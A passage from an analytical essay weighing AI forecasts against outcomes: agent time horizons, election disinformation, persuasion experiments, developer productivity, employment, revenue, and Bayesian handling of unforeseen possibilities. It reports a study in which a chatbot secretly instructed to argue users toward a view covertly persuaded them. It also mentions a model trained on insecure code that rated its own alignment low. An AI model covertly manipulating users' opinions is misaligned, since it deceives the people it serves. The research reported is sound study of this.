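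Eleven days later, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued almost the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about agents doing real work for their own staff. As his measure, he used the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time.

| Benchmark figure | Times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon | Times longer than Google's |
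|---|---|---|
| METR trend, for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR trend, for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row starts from a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the trend or the scenario predicted, so the gap is widening.

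Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour neat, self-contained problems because a computer must be able to score the answers as right or wrong, while real work is full of vague goals and missing information. He thinks the forecasters did their best before such data existed, and were sometimes remarkably accurate, but should now change their minds. He also calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to redact the strongest evidence for such an important claim, and wants every company to publish figures like OpenAI's.

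METR agrees with much of the explanation. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although performance on both improved at similar rates. METR also states on its page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work.

### What the companies' figures measure

Naam's OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, and his Google data from the document that accompanied its Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI measured how often agents finished real tasks from researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs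 a finished model.

The 46% figure suggests that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 50% success is roughly three hours. METR's best figure at 50% is 27 hours, about nine times as long. This gap is far smaller than Naam's 33 or 133 times, which depends heavily on requiring 80% reliability, though his calculation isn't wrong.

The ratio of 133 also depends on an extrapolation, because Naam did not have METR's measurements for the newest models and estimated them from scores on the capability index. He estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September, but in November METR's new tasks gave about the same figure for the 50% horizon. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's 80% figure would be around five hours, and the ratio would fall to about 27. One reply Naam lists is that the index may not be the ideal measure, and here it does seem to have made the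 benchmark trend look more extreme than METR's later results.

Another reply is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a fix to a problem that has none, or leave out a fact the agent needs. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On METR's usual curve, that reduces the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore explain a good part of the gap at 80%. Managers would still face the problem, because they can't always tell in advance which requests are impossible.

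METR and OpenAI may also be timing different people. METR's times are for newcomers to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may be for its own researchers, who know the code well. If so, the small experiment in which contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers offers a rough way to compare them. By that ratio, METR's 27 hours could correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours for OpenAI's researchers, a range that includes OpenAI's estimate of about three hours. This suggests that the figures at 50% success may not conflict.

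OpenAI's statements can sound much stronger than its figures. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports from the same data that more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. Both findings can be true, because an agent can sometimes do a task of several days and still need help with most half-day tasks.

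A third reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This would reconcile his figures with METR's study, but nobody outside the company can check it, because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

Naam's point about slow growth is important if it holds up, but it covers only four months. The tasks may also have become harder without becoming longer, because people who find that an agent handles easy work start giving it harder work. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If the tasks did get harder, the success rate measured at a given task length could stay flat while the agents improved. Re-running the same real tasks with each new model would show whether this had happened.

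### Research ideas

The AI Futures Project's forecast requires AI that can decide what to try as well as speed up programming. METR's November tests suggest that models are still weak at deciding what to try. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its study of Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at the company saw early signs that it soon might.

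All of this is consistent with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. Research can go much faster without agents inventing anything if people choose the ideas and agents write the code and run the experiments. But this makes it harder to extrapolate from that doubling to the pace of research without people. Writing code faster stops helping once the researchers can't supply good ideas fast enough.

### What the two sides disagree about

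There is surprisingly little disagreement about what agents can do now. Naam accepts that they are impressive, and METR accepts that they are much weaker on messy work. Their published numbers may even be compatible after allowing for different success rates and human times. The main dispute over current facts is about Anthropic's redacted evidence, which outsiders can accept only on METR's word.

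They disagree more about what the tests represent. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is mostly about scores on well-specified tasks, and METR calls the link to wider abilities uncertain. Epoch AI similarly found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The AI Futures Project treats these gains as a good guide to the research abilities that matter, while Naam treats them as a poor guide to real work. Naam has the better evidence for today's agents, since success on actual tasks is a more direct measure of real work than any benchmark. His evidence is less informative about 2027, because agents can improve quickly on both tests and real work even if a large gap remains between the two.

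The forecasts diverge on the trend, which is also where there is the least data. If horizons in real work double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, OpenAI's three hours would become about 40 by the end of 2027, still only about one working week for a researcher. The AI Futures Project could be right only if growth sped up further, or if long research projects broke down into short tasks as neatly as Cotra thought they might.

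## Forecasts of disinformation, productivity and revenue

The gap between tests and real work extends beyond software. Models have become much better at writing, arguing and programming, but their effects on elections, output and employment have so far been smaller than many people expected. The main exception is revenue, which has not fallen short of expectations.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

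OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing fake or abusive posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI gave no numbers or dates, so its warning can't be scored as a forecast.

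OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, to give people time to study each one. By then, one of its partners had found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and another had shown that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. It expected the problems to grow with larger models.

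One of the four fears, that AI would be used for scams and fraud, has clearly come true since. Bengio and colleagues describe this use as well documented, although they found little systematic data on how common it is. The biggest test of the fear of mass-produced falsehood came in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections.

### The 2024 elections

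In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned of a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and of fabricated evidence of fraud in the American presidential election.

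Researchers found much less AI disinformation than forecast. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine Wired. Half were not meant to deceive, and they judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

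These counts include only what somebody noticed. A fake video of a politician attracts attention, but a paragraph by a good language model looks like one written by a person, so the counts are least informative about the kind of text OpenAI had worried about.

Some researchers had predicted the outcome. In October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were exaggerated. They wrote that there was already far more false content than people wanted to read, and that those who did read it mostly sought it out because it suited their views. If so, making false content easier to produce would change little.

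### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns used AI in ads much more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By October the project had found 220, and spending had passed $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

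The Republicans lost the elections and control of Congress. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had failed, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the ads and foreign interference.

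An election result is poor evidence of whether advertising worked, though. The Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and nobody randomly assigned which districts saw them. Experts also told CNA that the real harm may have been deeper division and less trust, which vote counts can't measure.

At least one foreign operation closely matched OpenAI's 2019 list. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories before OpenAI stopped the effort.

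*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the election. Most political questions put to chatbots were about facts, such as the date of the vote, rather than whom to vote for.

AI's clearest effect on the midterms was probably voters' opposition to data centres, an effect the 2019 announcement did not mention. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to these buildings, which house the computers that train and run the models, helped shape several important races. Groups that favoured faster AI development spent heavily and struggled to win.

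### Persuasion in a test

Language models can still be persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reported two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which chatbots changed people's views more than standard campaign ads did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about something unpolitical:

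| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. As coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

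The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found both about equally persuasive.

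In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

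### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in that study had agreed to spend 15 minutes on a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to a political argument. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used a normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

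| Measure | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% of those assigned to the chatbot still had not seen a mention.

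Lack of contact with the arguments explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of meeting an argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who met one was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect probably also faded with time. It was about three times as large as the overall effect among people who had given the chatbot an opening to argue in the last day before the final survey, although these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

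The covert instructions led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that gave stronger instructions would presumably persuade more users but also annoy more of them.

The estimate of a one-point shift is too imprecise to rule out zero. If the shift is real and 30% of voters used such a chatbot, the total would move by 0.3 points, enough to decide a very close race. Velez and colleagues picked an issue on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they only changed the chatbot's instructions, and a developer might get a larger effect by training a model to persuade.

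### What AI did for experienced programmers

The best-known comparison of productivity forecasts with results is a trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. It also asked outside experts to predict the result.

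| Forecast or measurement | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| The programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Measured, late 2025, some of the same programmers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Measured, late 2025, new programmers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

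A task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, when the programmers had expected 46. They knew their projects extremely well, so a model about as useful as a capable newcomer couldn't add much. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting them.

The fourth row is the most worrying result for forecasters. Even people who had just done the work misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, so surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them should be read with a good deal of caution.

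The later measurements come from METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), and they probably understate the benefit. By late 2025 many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks from the study because they might have to do them without AI, and those tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most. If AI halved the time for half of all tasks and did nothing for the rest, the average saving would be 25%, but a study that included only the rest would measure no saving. METR believed that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but could not say by how much. The experts' forecasts for early 2025 were clearly too high, but might have been reasonable for a year or two later.

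### Output and employment

Forecasts for whole economies are harder to score because most cover a decade. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise American productivity, for given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over the same period. Spread evenly, these gains would be about 0.7% and 0.07% a year. Growth normally fluctuates by more than either amount, so the lack of large effects so far fits both estimates, and a few years of data can't show which is closer.

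Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more testable forecast in May 2025. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The first year passed without this happening, but the forecast runs until 2030.

Studies of particular groups of workers have found different effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the study found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects above 1%. Its data end in 2024, before agents became useful. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI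 had fallen 13% relative to other jobs since late 2022. Higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic may explain some of that decline.

Call centres are a good place to look for job losses, since chatbots do very similar work. In April 2024 K. Krithivasan, head of the Indian technology company Tata Consultancy Services, told the Financial Times that AI could leave minimal need for call centres in as little as a year. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The Philippine industry, one of the world's largest, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its own association.

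Krithivasan was therefore far too early, but the change is larger than the 5.3% decline suggests, because the industry had been growing for more than ten years. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread, which is consistent with AI being a cause but doesn't prove it. The decline has also hurt people who found other work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who left the industry moved into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

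### Revenue and public concern

By contrast, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey for 2025 predicted several benchmark scores well, but they expected much less revenue than the companies earned. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its recent rate, for example twelve times last month's sales.

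Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still much too low.

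The following year's forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected by forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

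These totals depend on an accounting choice. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, the developer can count the whole payment as revenue or only the share it receives. Anthropic counts the whole payment. News reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but Axios reported in October that this figure had been adjusted upward to match Anthropic's method, and that OpenAI's own method gave about $20 billion less. In December, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, almost unchanged in two months. OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled and says it is growing rapidly.

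A rough test is to shrink every total above by the same proportion, from 70 to 50. The $30.4 billion for 2025 would become about $22 billion, still well above the forecast of $16 billion. The $100 billion for July 2026 would become about $71 billion, which no longer exceeds the superforecasters' $90 billion, though revenue would have five more months to grow. The 2025 forecast was therefore too low whichever side of the dispute is right, but the size of the 2026 miss is less certain.

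Language models can bring in high revenue and still have small effects on the economy. The United States produces more than $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so even $100 billion of revenue, some of it from other countries, is about 0.3% of that. High revenue can also come with large losses. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means customers were paying much less than the service cost.

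By contrast, far fewer Americans named technology as the country's most important problem than the same respondents had forecast. Some had forecast more than 5%, because they expected job losses and fears about safety to alarm people. But the question misses people who worry about AI but worry more about something else, such as prices. The anger over data centres in 2026 suggests that these forecasters may have been partly wrong about what would upset voters, as well as somewhat early.

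### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed explanation of why effects lag behind capabilities in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. After a model improves, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use the products, and organisations must change their structure, rules and habits to benefit. Each step can only go so fast, and a better model mostly speeds up the first.

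Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came nearly 40 years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

A short calculation shows why speeding up one part of a job may not help much. If AI does a share *f* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

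1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If AI can speed up only 30% of a job (*f* = 0.3), the whole job gets at most about 1.4 times faster, however fast the AI is. The other 70% may be meetings, approvals and checking, which only reorganisation can shorten.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on models staying weak, which makes it stronger than ordinary scepticism. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides expected models to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon and agreed that models might still fail at mundane tasks, so the test scores of 2026 don't refute the theory that AI is a normal technology. They also agreed that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future, but they disagree about how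 likely that is.

In a guide to their essay that September, the two had also explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Social media was a normal technology in their sense, and few people foresaw its effects. Their theory is about how fast effects arrive, not which ones to expect.

The evidence on elections, programmers and Danish workers fits their view well. But they expect change to take decades, and people have used ChatGPT for only four years. Slow change and delayed but rapid change would look almost the same over that period.

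### Sudden change, fast adoption and successful prevention

Critics reply that a delay can end abruptly. If an AI system gets one in 20 insurance claims wrong, the insurer needs people to check every claim, so it can't save much labour. If the error rate falls to one in 2,000, the insurer may stop checking most of them. Employment could therefore stay flat for years while the system improves, then drop quickly. An agent that uses the same software and messages as an office worker would also spare the company much of the reorganisation that electric motors required.

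Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on reliability suggests that an employer has to know a model's error rate before relying on the model. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000, an employer must see about 6,000 cases in a row without an error. A large call centre handles that many in a day, whereas a surgical department may need years. Abrupt change is therefore most plausible where there are many cases and mistakes quickly become obvious.

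The uncertainty creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

The speed of adoption is another point against comparing AI with electricity. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than the personal computer. They count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems by the start of 2026, including more than half the population in some countries. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can try a free chatbot on a phone they already own, which is much easier than buying a computer, and that how much people use AI matters more. They cite a 2024 American survey in which about 40% of adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has since grown somewhat faster than expected. Most LEAP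 forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and according to Todd the figure was 5.7%.

A correct warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that unrequested calls with AI-generated voices were illegal, and 20 technology companies agreed to detect and label deceptive election content. Without the earlier warnings, the regulator and the companies might have reacted more slowly. Their precautions may partly explain why few deepfakes followed.

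Prevention can't explain all of the missing effects, because in some cases nobody prevented anything. Anyone could download the full GPT-2 from November 2019. Campaigns spent $187 million on AI ads in 2026, when there was no federal law on AI in elections. Velez and colleagues tried to make their covert chatbot persuasive, but it still moved opinion very little. Prevention is a better explanation for the operations that companies shut down, like the Iranian one, though nobody can measure what effect those would have had otherwise.

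## How to reason about possibilities nobody has thought of

The forecasts about elections, jobs and revenue were answers to questions that somebody had asked. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, its staff apparently hadn't asked whether users would grieve for it, so they had made no forecast about that. People still have to decide how much probability to set aside for possibilities they haven't thought of, and how to adjust their other beliefs when one of them occurs. Philosophers and economists have done most of the work on these problems, mostly using examples unrelated to AI.

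### Why ordinary updating cannot add a possibility

In the standard Bayesian account, a person spreads probabilities that add up to 1 over a list of possibilities. When she learns that something is true, she deletes every possibility that conflicts with it and scales up the rest in proportion. The new probability of a hypothesis *H* after learning *E* is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*).

Suppose a manager thinks users will welcome a replacement model (0.7), not notice it (0.2) or complain about missing features (0.1). If she learns that they have noticed, she can rule out the second possibility, and the others rise to 0.875 and 0.125. No evidence could lead her to believe that users are mourning the old model, because that possibility isn't on her list. Adding it with a probability of zero wouldn't help, since Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by some factor and the result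 would still be zero. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) makes the general point that in the Bayesian framework, a person's universe of possibilities can only shrink as she learns.

The list also makes her much too confident. Her three probabilities add up to 1, so she is certain that one of the three things will happen. The philosopher de Canson points out in *On Algebra Relativisation* that someone in this position should be willing to bet her life on it. A filmgoer who can name only thrillers and comedies would have to bet her life that tonight's film is one or the other. That is absurd, because being unable to name another genre doesn't mean she thinks there isn't one.

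### The catch-all

An obvious fix is to add "something else" to the list. This entry is called the catch-all, and the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed it in 1970. The manager could give the catch-all a probability of 0.1, and it would cover mourning even though she had never thought of it.

To update on evidence, one has to know how probable it would be under each hypothesis, and "something else" is too vague to give that probability. For example, researchers trained a model on insecure code and then saw it rate its own alignment very low. With invented numbers, one of them might have given a 50% probability to the training having broken the model, 30% to the model only describing its bad code, and 20% to something else. Suppose the low ratings had a 2% chance under the first hypothesis and a 10% chance under the second. If they had a 1% chance under "something else", its probability would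 fall from 20% to about 5%. If they had a 50% chance, it would rise to about 71%, and she has no basis for choosing between the two figures.

Her second named hypothesis is now three times as probable as her first, whatever she assumes about the catch-all. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore recommended comparing only the theories that people already have. This works for choosing between them, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether to look for another.

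Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic objection in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. They argue that "everything else" has a definite meaning only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which a person who needs a catch-all can't survey. They admit that this objection may be too strong, because people reason perfectly well with vague ideas such as "some unusual road incident".

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) gives the best defence of the catch-all. Her main point is that we can know something about a possibility without knowing what it is. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book from a friend and can think of only two genres, novels and poetry. If she knows that the friend loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is probably neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories scientists have abandoned can likewise be confident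 that the right theory is one nobody has yet formulated. Many named hypotheses are also hard to assess. A layperson who has heard of supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than "some other theory".

De Canson also argues that the catch-all is required. Under the rules of probability, anyone who gives a probability to a statement must also give one to its negation. A reader who gives a probability to the book being a novel or poetry therefore already gives one to its being neither, which is the catch-all. Thinking of a new possibility only divides the catch-all's probability. For example, a reader might start with 0.5 on a novel, 0.3 on poetry and 0.2 on something else. If the reader then thinks of short stories, the 0.2 might become 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for anything else. The other two probabilities can stay the same, so orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate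 the new possibility.

This seems right about whether one can sensibly have a catch-all. But knowing the friend's taste only helps to set the probability of "something else", not how probable a particular observation, such as the weight of the parcel, would be if "something else" were true. The researcher looking at the strange self-ratings needed the latter probability. De Canson's account also gives no way to divide the 0.2.

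### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø, who are economists, proposed a rule for people whose list simply gets longer. When a new possibility appears, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. If P<sub>0</sub> is a person's probability before and P<sub>1</sub> is her probability after, then for any two old possibilities *E* and *F*

P<sub>1</sub>(*E*) / P<sub>1</sub>(*F*) = P<sub>0</sub>(*E*) / P<sub>0</sub>(*F*).

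Suppose someone gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.6 and hypothesis B a probability of 0.4, then thinks of a third, C, and gives it 0.2. Under "reverse Bayesianism", A and B must share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio of 3 to 2, so A gets 0.48 and B gets 0.32. If she later rules out C, ordinary Bayesian updating returns A and B to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule gets its name because it performs that update in reverse.

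In their model, a state of the world specifies what each available action would lead to. With two actions and two possible results, there are 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 states. Discovering a third result raises the number to 3<sup>2</sup> = 9, five of them new. Discovering a third action instead raises it to 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, because each old state splits in two according to what the new action would do. Steele and Stefánsson call the first kind of change expansion and the second refinement. The ratio rule covers both, but after a refinement it applies to the old states as wholes. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the model to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities.

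The rule does not determine the 0.2 assigned to C. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine its starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the model, but the 0.2 is usually the number that matters most to anyone worried about unforeseen effects.

### When the ratios should change

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) shows that the rule can't hold in general, using two counterexamples that appear to have the same formal structure. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you find out that some coins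 show Stonehenge instead.

If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, these are the natural results:

| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or a lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not considered |
| After, the singer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After, the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the singer case, Bob and the landlord stay equally likely, as the ratio rule requires. In the coin case, the coin is still fair, so the whole 0.2 has to come out of the probability of a lion. Heads and a lion were equally likely before and are now 5 to 3, which violates the rule. Applying the rule to heads and tails instead of heads and a lion would fix the coin case, but the same change would give the wrong answer for the singer, because the probability that the singer is a tenant should rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

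The two lists have the same structure and start with the same numbers, so a rule that uses only those can't give both answers. Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes even to possibilities they haven't consciously considered, and that these attitudes guide how their beliefs change. For example, a first-time visitor to a communal flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished, though neither had considered the possibility. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, interprets the same cases differently. He divides the growth of awareness into two stages, in which people first revise the set of possibilities and then extend their beliefs to it. He argues that the ratio rule can't be properly stated without a theory of the first stage.

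A new idea can also change how you interpret old evidence. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner, who said she was working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. You should now think an affair less likely relative to ordinary friendship, although you have seen nothing new. A defender of the rule could say that you first became aware of the new possibility, keeping the ratios between the old probabilities, and then changed your mind in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson answer that no evidence would prompt the second step, and that the only reason to separate the steps is to rescue the rule.

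Forecasts of AI can go wrong in the same way. A forecaster in 2021 might consider whether the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2022 will be nearer 13% or 50%, having only pictured models that answer directly. She then realizes that a model could write out its steps first. This is a refinement, since both scores can now come about with or without written steps. Under the ratio rule, she would keep the same odds between 13% and 50%. But she should raise the odds of 50%, because written steps would make a high score much easier to reach.

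The rule is still a sensible default when the new possibility doesn't change the relative likelihood of the old ones. There seems to be no case for treating it as more than a default. Pettigrew found that the standard arguments for ordinary updating, which all support the same rule for new evidence, support different rules for new possibilities.

### Expecting a surprise without knowing its content

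All these rules apply after somebody has thought of the new possibility. Before that, a person can still suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson argue that she can expect to become aware of something new without being able to predict what it will be. For example, people go to film festivals partly to discover kinds of film they have never heard of, and they can weigh that prospect against an evening at home.

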